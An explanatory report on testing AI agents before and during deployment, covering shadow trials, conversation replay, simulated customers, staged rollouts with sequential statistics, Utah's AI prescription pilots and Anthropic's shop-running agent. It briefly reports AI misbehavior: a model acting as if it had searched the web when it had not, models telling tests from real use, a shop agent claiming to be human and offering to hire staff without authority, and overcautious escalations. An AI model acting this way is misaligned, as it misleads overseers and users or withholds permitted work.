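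Advice that follows clinical guidelines can still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model was advising clinicians. The model's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but the panel found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%.

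Later outcomes make a better standard if they don't depend on the decisions under test. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting obstructed kidneys on ultrasound images, and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but surgery also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgment. If the model correctly found an obstruction that the surgeon chose not to operate on, the study would have counted the model as wrong. An insurer has the same problem if it uses successful appeals to identify wrongful refusals, because many customers never appeal.

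### How much evidence exists

Few agents have been tested in anything close to live use, even in medicine. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* found that 103 studies relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 used simulated settings, 30 used past clinical data and only 6 were pilot deployments. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that silent trials can bridge the gap between tests on old data and live use, but that their methods are not yet standardized.

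Published shadow trials of agents in customer service, IT operations or insurance claims seem to be rarer still. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could only investigate, and two could make changes. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. Companies may be running shadow trials without publishing them, but an employer would still need its own because its cases and its staff's error rates differ from other companies'. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for local evaluation in medicine.

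### What happens once the agent acts

When an agent's decisions take effect, people respond to them. If the agent pays every repair estimate below $1,000 without question, garages may start sending estimates for $990. A shadow run can't reveal this, because the garages are still responding to the human handler's decisions.

An agent's effect also depends on how colleagues respond to its output. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, and 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. Nobody could have predicted how clinicians would use the model's advice from an assessment of the advice alone, even a perfect one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model's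 help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial found the assistance safe, but any benefit was probably modest.

How much a shadow run misses depends on the work. Whether to pay a complete claim is a one-shot decision, because the file stays the same whatever the agent does. The insurer can replay thousands of such decisions, but where the agent and the human handler disagreed, it won't learn how the agent's choice would have turned out. If the agent would have refused a claim that the handler paid, nobody finds out whether the customer would have appealed.

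Off-policy evaluation is a partial remedy. It uses cases that people decided to estimate what would have happened if the agent had decided them. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials. Suppose handlers refuse 10% of claims for old water damage and the agent would refuse them all. The insurer can estimate the results of the agent's decisions by counting the outcome of each refusal ten times. But the estimate may be wrong if handlers refused those claims for reasons that the file doesn't record, such as a suspicious phone call. The method also can't be used if handlers never refuse claims for old water damage, because there are no outcomes to count.

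Interactive work is harder to test in a shadow deployment. When a handler phones a driver about a sore neck, she adds a note to the file, so the shadow agent gets the information about the injury even if it would never have asked. If the agent would have asked a different question, nobody knows how the driver would have answered. The comparison is therefore fair only until the agent and the handler first act differently.

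The insurer can restart the agent at every step, giving it the handler's history and asking only for the next step. But the insurer then won't see how errors build up, and Huo and colleagues point out that one flawed early step can affect everything that follows. An agent that chooses an acceptable next step 98% of the time would get through a 20-step claim without an error only 67% of the time.

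### Replaying conversations and simulating tools

OpenAI has tested this kind of replay in a study covering four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on live conversations to check their forecasts.

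When the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Replay's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For this model, replay also did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

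Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether they came from tests. It classified almost every transcript from conventional evaluations as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Replay is harder when the agent uses tools. When a shadow agent tries to pay a claim, the software has to return a result. If it returns an error, the agent may start working around a problem that doesn't exist. If it reports success, the agent may check the account and find that no money has moved.

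For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from their own staff. They gave a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, a response that looks real to the judge can still be wrong.

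An insurer can also let the agent make real changes to a disposable copy of its systems. GitHub recommends this for testing permissions, duplicates and simultaneous actions, and distinguishes it from a preview, which only shows what a workflow would do. Using a copy of its claims database, the insurer might discover that the agent pays twice if the connection drops during a payment. The test can't show how customers would respond to the agent, because no customers use the copy.

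### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents by having language models play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were too polite, gave too much information at the start and rarely got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent would ask.

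The insurer can't correct for this by subtracting 14 points from the score, because simulators can also make an agent look worse. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that on retail tasks where an agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans. Some of this is probably chance, since the tasks were grouped by the results of only five simulated runs each. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

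Testing with a single simulated customer also hides differences between real ones. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current agent would probably score differently. An insurer would still need to recruit people who speak like its customers to find out whether the gap remains.

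*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) overstates what simulation can establish. It concludes that an agent that questions distressed customers and routes their cases is safe and suitable for high-stakes work, but its tests relied on synthetic scenarios, which can't show how a frightened customer would react. The automated ratings of empathy and frustration also matched human ratings only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators more modestly, for broad comparisons between agents, and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones.

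### What a good result justifies

If the agent does well in a shadow run, the insurer can justify a first limited trial in which a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. The reviewer can stop a mistake while the insurer learns how customers and colleagues respond. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar order for high-risk uses: shadow deployment, then a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs. The third is silent evaluation, which comes before both a randomized trial and a study of how clinicians use the software.

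The trial should have the same mix of cases as the shadow run. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of windshield claims and 8% of injury claims wrong. In a shadow run with 95% windshield claims and 5% injury claims, its overall error rate would be about 0.9%. At a desk with an even split, the same agent would get more than 4% wrong. The insurer should therefore report results separately for each kind of claim and limit the trial to the kinds the agent handled well.

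Even with the same cases, the agent's first real payment will be the first test of the live payment connection, so the insurer should start with small payments that it can recover.

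## Staged rollouts

A staged rollout starts with a small piece of real work. Before the claims agent makes its first payment, the insurer might write down a plan like this one:

| Stage | Claims the agent handles | Who checks its work | What has widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random 10% of windshield claims under $1,000 | A handler releases each payment | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The same 10% | The agent pays; an auditor reads every claim the next day | Authority |
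| 3 | All windshield claims under $1,000 | An auditor reads every claim the next day | Share of cases |
| 4 | The same claims | An auditor reads a random tenth | Authority |
| 5 | Dent repairs under $3,000 as well | A handler releases each payment for a dent | Kind of case |

Each stage expands only one aspect of the agent's work. If errors rise at stage 3, the likely cause is the larger volume of claims, because the agent's authority and the kind of claim it handles have not changed.

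The 10% of claims given to the agent should be a random sample. If handlers choose which claims to pass on, they may keep the difficult ones, which would make the agent's record look better than it should. Random sampling also makes the handlers' own claims from the same weeks a fair comparison, because a hailstorm or a rise in the price of glass affects both groups.

Even so, an agent that handles 10% of claims well may not handle all of them well, because garages have much more reason to learn its habits once it handles every claim.

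When an agent starts handling a new kind of claim, it returns to the closest supervision for that kind only, as a medical resident does when taking on a new activity.

Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for people to discover bad decisions. An insurer might have an agent start with windshield claims and move on to dents in a later stage. If each stage lasts a month and customers take up to eight months to appeal, the agent could be paying dent claims before anyone appeals a windshield decision from stage 1. Auditors can find some errors sooner by reading the files, but not errors that the files don't show.

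### Stopping and going back

The insurer should decide in advance what will stop the rollout, and write it down. A single payment to a fraudster might stop it immediately, and ordinary errors might do so only after they pass a set number. Without a written rule, a manager who has promised savings is likely to explain away each bad week and let the rollout continue.

Stopping the rollout is only useful if people can take the work back. Suppose the agent settles 100 claims a day and a handler settles 20. To take over the next morning, the insurer needs five handlers who have time to spare and still remember how to do the job. It could keep some of that capacity by permanently having handlers settle a random tenth of the claims. This would reduce the savings, but it would also let the insurer keep comparing the agent's work with human work.

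Once someone notices the fault, the insurer also has to find the claims the agent has already got wrong. It can do this much faster if it has recorded which version of the agent decided each claim and what instructions that version had.

### Checking until the agent passes

Suppose the insurer would accept an agent that gets 1% of windshield claims wrong, but not one that gets 3% wrong. It could check 520 claims and promote the agent if it finds no more than 9 errors. An agent with a 3% error rate would then have about a 5% chance of passing, and an agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 96% chance.

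Those figures assume that the insurer runs the test once. If it gives a failed agent another 520 claims after each failure and stops at the first pass, the agent with the 3% error rate has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts and a 40% chance within ten, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

If the insurer adds new claims to the old ones instead of starting a fresh count, a bad agent's chance of passing still grows with each check, but more slowly. If the insurer makes five evenly spaced checks of the growing record and applies the 5% standard each time, the agent's total chance of passing is about 13%.

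Waiting for a run of correct claims is a weaker test than checking a fixed set. An agent that gets 1.2% of claims wrong has only a 5% chance of getting 250 particular claims all right. But if an insurer promotes the agent after any 250 correct claims in a row, it will eventually qualify, on average after about 1,600 claims.

Sequential tests correct for checking the results repeatedly. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War so that inspectors of military supplies could stop testing as soon as they had enough evidence. In a simple version for the insurer, the agent starts with a score of 1. Each claim it handles correctly multiplies the score by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, because an agent with a 1% error rate is slightly more likely to get a claim right than one with a 3% error rate. Each claim it gets wrong divides the score by 3, because the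 worse agent makes three times as many errors. The agent moves up a stage if its score reaches 20 and goes back to shadow deployment if the score falls to 1/20.

| Errors so far | Moves up at claim number | Goes back if the latest error came by claim number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | – |
| 1 | 202 | – |
| 2 | 257 | – |
| 3 | 312 | 17 |
| 4 | 367 | 72 |
| 5 | 421 | 127 |

The insurer can update this score after every claim without inflating false approvals. For an agent with a 3% error rate, the average effect of one more claim is to multiply the score by

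0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. If he starts with $1 and can't borrow, he has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, whatever he bets and whenever he stops. For the same reason, a bad agent has at most a 5% chance of ever moving up.

The test is also quicker, averaging about 300 claims for an agent with a 1% error rate, compared with 520 in the fixed test. An agent with a 2% error rate could pass or fail, so the insurer has to choose the two error rates carefully.

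If updating the score after every claim is too much trouble, the insurer can plan five checks of the results and apply a stricter standard at each. If a bad agent has about a 1.7% chance of passing each check, instead of 5%, its chance of passing at least one stays at about 5%.

An insurer can still check for harm every day, as long as it considers promoting the agent only at planned points. Frequent checks produce false approvals only if a check can lead to approval. Daily checks that can only stop the rollout will produce some false alarms, which take up time but don't hurt customers.

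### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is trying staged rollouts in medicine and has published many of the terms. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company's product. It did this in October 2025 for Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

A patient who wants a refill proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. The system initially covered 191 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, and it can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

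Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the phase two review rate as 10%, but the contract requires 100%.

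The contract lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it doesn't set the figures Doctronic has to reach. The state can amend the plan or end the contract at any time, but nothing in the contract automatically returns the rollout to an earlier phase.

The state set more exact requirements for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants and hands the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate between doctors and the AI of more than 98% on the first 250 requests, which doctors review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterward.

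These thresholds allow 4 disagreements in the first phase and 9 in the second, but the phases include too few cases to reveal much about rare harms. An AI that falls short of the standard could also pass by luck. If doctors would disagree with it on 2% of all requests, just short of the standard, it has a 44% chance of passing the first phase. If they would disagree on 3%, it has a 13% chance. The state's summary of the terms includes no limit on attempts, and three attempts would raise those chances to 82% and 34%.

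### Doctronic's first five months

The state published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommendations, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious.

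Out of 100 requests, the first doctor would have disagreed with the AI about 15 times. In 6 or 7 of these, the AI would have renewed a prescription that the doctor wanted to look into further. In the other 9, it would have escalated a case that the doctor thought it could handle.

Both published accounts give percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Readers can't work out the number from the phase either, because one patient can renew several drugs. If doctors reviewed 100 recommendations, an agreement rate of 91% would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would narrow to about 89% to 93%.

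The 97% figure is the least informative because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. The second doctor overruled the first on about 6% of all recommendations. If both had reviewed everything and were equally strict, the second would also have objected to about 6% that the first approved, and both would have approved only about 85%. The same reviews can therefore support a figure of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether both doctors, one doctor or either doctor has to approve.

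On the same assumption, the two doctors would agree about 88% of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Legion's thresholds look strange in comparison, because even an excellent AI couldn't reach 98% unless its cases were much easier, the reviewers tended to go along with it, or disagreement was defined more narrowly. Stable antidepressant renewals may well be easier. But a threshold higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other puts pressure on the reviewers as well as on the AI.

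A better test for moving to the next phase would compare how often doctors disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside a measured rate of disagreement between people. It also expects them to publish the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it.

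Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. They may have been fair, but their employer can't expand until the reviews go well. The AI had also already recommended the renewals they reviewed, which could have influenced their judgment. A blinded comparison would have prevented this.

The reviewers also couldn't easily see what the AI had missed, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record might add, including kidney tests, blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention a failing kidney, both the AI and the reviewer may approve the renewal, and the case counts as agreement.

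The memorandum replies that doctors often approve ordinary refills with equally little information, and that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of them with little individual review. That is a fair point about double standards, but the memorandum also concedes that a long record matters most in chronic illness. It cites the drug list as some reassurance, saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself says kidney tests matter.

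Agreement is also weak evidence that patients did well. A renewal can last 90 days, and an unsuitable drug may cause harm slowly. Doctronic has to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who ends up in the hospital may never tell the company that renewed her prescription.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

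The overcautious escalations are reassuring in a new system, and the state isn't in a hurry to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. But the 91% wouldn't apply to the extra approvals, because those are cases the AI now passes to a doctor.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the program only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

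The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic responded, in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that it was following the process as designed.

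The reply gave a good reason not to suspend phase one, during which the AI couldn't send anything to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. It answered the board's main concern less well, because phase one is meant to determine whether the AI may later renew prescriptions before a doctor looks at them. A promise to act on missed benchmarks is also hard to enforce when the contract gives no figures.

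The objection still had an effect. The state set up a working group with the board, and its May memorandum responded to board members' concerns about particular drugs. It proposed dropping flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three blood thinners, it proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each refill and that patients see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year after that.

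The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that flecainide has left the list, along with the headache drug butalbital. It also says that the threshold for moving to phase two has changed. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, though the signed contract counts patients rather than prescriptions. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, and the state still has to approve the move.

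Under the old rule, 250 easy renewals of blood pressure pills could have moved blood thinners up too. The contract lists at least nine classes of drugs. If the new rule treats each class as a group, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group moves up. Rarely used drugs may never move up, which seems right because the AI will have had little testing on them.

In July 2026, Doctronic was still in phase one but expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In its answers, which now cover this autumn's new pilots, the state mentions no move to phase two. It gives October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's first term and leaves any extension to a separate decision. It has also started an independent evaluation to validate the company's data.

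### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah announced more medical pilots and a partnership with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises. Neither pilot had begun by early October. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

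Nolla Health's pilot takes the biggest step, because its AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample.

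| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Renewals of common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions of acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
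| Agreement rate required | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The 95% comes from the state's account of these pilots, which describes stricter rules than the press report in some ways. Two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, so either can block it, whereas Doctronic's 97% required only one approval. The AI can't advance if it has missed even one case that its safety rules should have stopped. If a patient suffers severe harm, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to having a doctor review every prescription.

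Nolla's gates cover fewer patients than those in the refill pilots, although a first prescription is a harder decision than a refill. That is defensible because Nolla's errors can do less harm. Its AI can choose only among approved skin treatments, and its rules exclude minors, pregnant patients and severe acne. A wrong acne cream is usually a nuisance, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. Clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure comes from Nolla itself.

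The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* now asks applicants to specify from the start benchmarks for each phase change and a procedure for going back a phase if results get worse.

### How well people check an agent's work

Some companies also seem to be returning to human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of people whose organizations use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said their organizations let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building toward that within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

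Companies rarely change their plans that much in a month. The surveys had different, self-selected respondents, and only 140 people answered the August one, so some of the fall may reflect who took part. The share also fell, from 88% to 61%, among people with the final say on buying AI.

In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test before deployment said that an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. It is therefore common for companies to see an agent or feature fail in public after it passes an internal test. The 61% isn't a failure rate, though, since a company that releases fifty features has many more chances to see one fail than a company that releases two.

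A human reviewer catches such failures only by paying attention, but people who oversee a mostly reliable machine tend to stop checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to point out.

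Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Reviewers are also worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. If reviewing prescriptions works the same way, doctors will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves.

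This is awkward for gates like Utah's, because an excellent AI and an inattentive doctor both produce a high agreement rate. Doctronic's reviewers clearly didn't approve everything, since they questioned 9% of renewals and called many escalations unnecessary. At 99% agreement, it would be much harder to tell whether reviewers were checking the AI's decisions or just approving them.

Planting errors is one way to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, and the software records whether the screener reports it. A hospital could similarly add prescription renewals with a known fault, such as a painkiller for a patient on blood thinners, to the doctors' queue and count how many they stop. The software would have to keep any that they approve from reaching a pharmacy.

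Suppose doctors catch 32 of 40 planted errors. This puts their catch rate at about 80%, though it could be between about 65% and 90%. If the same doctors find 8 real errors in 1,000 renewals, the AI probably made about 10. If they had caught only half the planted errors, the estimate would be about 16. An AI that passed a limit of 9 because the doctors found only 8 errors should then have failed.

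Errors planted to test whether doctors catch an agent's mistakes have to resemble the ones the agent really makes. A dose a hundred times too high is so obvious that catching it wouldn't show whether a doctor would notice a subtler mistake. Planting errors also tends to make reviewers look harder, because they know that some cases are fake. That is welcome, but a hospital that plants errors during the trial and then stops shouldn't expect its doctors to keep catching as many.

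## Probation on the job

An agent on probation does the whole job while a person stays ready to step in. An insurer might give it an entire claims desk for three months, including the inbox, the phone calls and the questions from other departments. This differs from a staged rollout, in which the agent might settle only windshield claims while a handler runs the desk and deals with everything else.

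### What only the whole role shows

On the Monday after a hailstorm, the claims desk might have 200 new claims, a complaint that needs an answer by noon and a customer stranded without a car. A benchmark or a shadow run presents claims one at a time, so neither shows which of these the agent would handle first. During the agent's probation, the insurer can check the log to see what order it chose and ask an experienced handler whether that order was sensible.

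Probation also tests the agent's memory over weeks. For example, the agent might promise on March 3 to call a customer back once the garage has found a part. At the end of the month, the insurer can collect every such promise from the agent's messages and count how many it kept. Colleagues can report whether the agent answers their questions and whether it still follows a correction they gave it a month ago.

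Work that an agent should do without being asked is harder to score, because the log doesn't record what the agent failed to notice. If the agent pays three nearly identical estimates from one garage, the log shows three ordinary payments. The insurer needs someone else to look for such omissions. A fraud analyst could read a whole month's claims and list what a good handler would have raised, and the insurer could count how many of those the agent raised. It should also count false alarms, or an agent that reported every coincidence would get a perfect score.

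Three months is long enough to measure ordinary errors but short for measuring rare failures or seeing how the agent handles unusual conditions. In that time, an office that handles 50,000 claims a year would see about 12,500 claims, but perhaps only one storm and one change of policy wording. Even if none of those claims ended in a severe failure, the upper confidence bound on the severe failure rate would be 240 per million, 30 times the limit of 8 in the earlier example. An insurer therefore still needs the other tests, and it also needs something to compare the agent's results with. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about agents and rank use in live operation below a controlled comparison of outcomes, because live use shows that people use a system but not that it improved results.

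### How bank staff behaved during and after probation

People often behave better on probation than they do later. *Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004) examined this difference at an Italian bank by counting the days of sick leave that 858 new employees took in each week of their first year. They had joined between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, a court could make the bank take back anyone it had dismissed without good reason and pay their lost wages.

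Sick leave took up 0.68% of working time during probation and 1.50% afterward, or 1.6 and 3.6 days in a 240-day working year. The same people appear in both periods, so the increase can't come from a change in who worked there. The increase also remained after the economists controlled for the month of hiring, the employee's age, sex and education, conditions at the branch, and any gradual trend over the year.

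Ichino and Riphahn consider two other explanations in their journal article on the bank, *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*. New employees might slowly learn how much absence their colleagues tolerate, or worry less about their careers as they settle in. Either would produce a gradual rise, but absence jumped when protection began. The study had no comparison group of new hires who stayed unprotected, so something else that happens after three months could have contributed to the jump.

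More absence doesn't necessarily mean worse work. Some employees probably came in ill during probation and infected their colleagues. But a bank that used the probation figure to predict later absence would have underestimated it by more than half. It would also have learned little about individuals. The average employee missed only 0.4 of a day in the 12 weeks, so at least 59% missed none, and their attendance records couldn't have shown which of them would be absent more often later.

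The bank's employees had a reason to change on a known date. An agent has no job to protect, but managers who read every file during a three-month probation are likely to stop when it ends. The agent may then seem to improve only because nobody is finding its mistakes. The insurer could keep auditing a random sample of claims in the same way after probation, without telling the agent when the period ends. It could then compare the error rates during and after probation, as the economists compared the two absence rates.

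### An agent that ran a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

The first phase used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted a month, according to The Decoder. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Two less dramatic failures in Anthropic's account are more useful to an employer. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount,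 it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. A pricing test could easily have missed both failures, because avoiding them required Claudius to notice an opportunity and to stick to its own decision.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

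One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research both the price and the delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose and waits lengthened, but the quotes became realistic. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

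No examiner would have thought to test for most of the remaining failures. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

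In both cases an employee stepped in, so people were still doing part of the role. They also approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and resolved Claudius's problems with customers. The shop's profits therefore overstate what the agent could have earned alone. An employer running a probation period should log each time someone steps in and how long it takes, and count that time as a cost of the agent.

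The customers changed too. Anthropic's employees were tiring of pressing Claudius for discounts, which made its job easier. When Anthropic let reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* try, they found new ways to get things free. The models, tools and instructions also kept changing during the second phase, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed or how any one version would have performed over the whole period.

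### An uneven record within one job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a much larger record of agents at work in a single profession, AI research. It covers the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to coding agents. The table gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

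| Work | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 – October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August 1 – October 18 | 25% |

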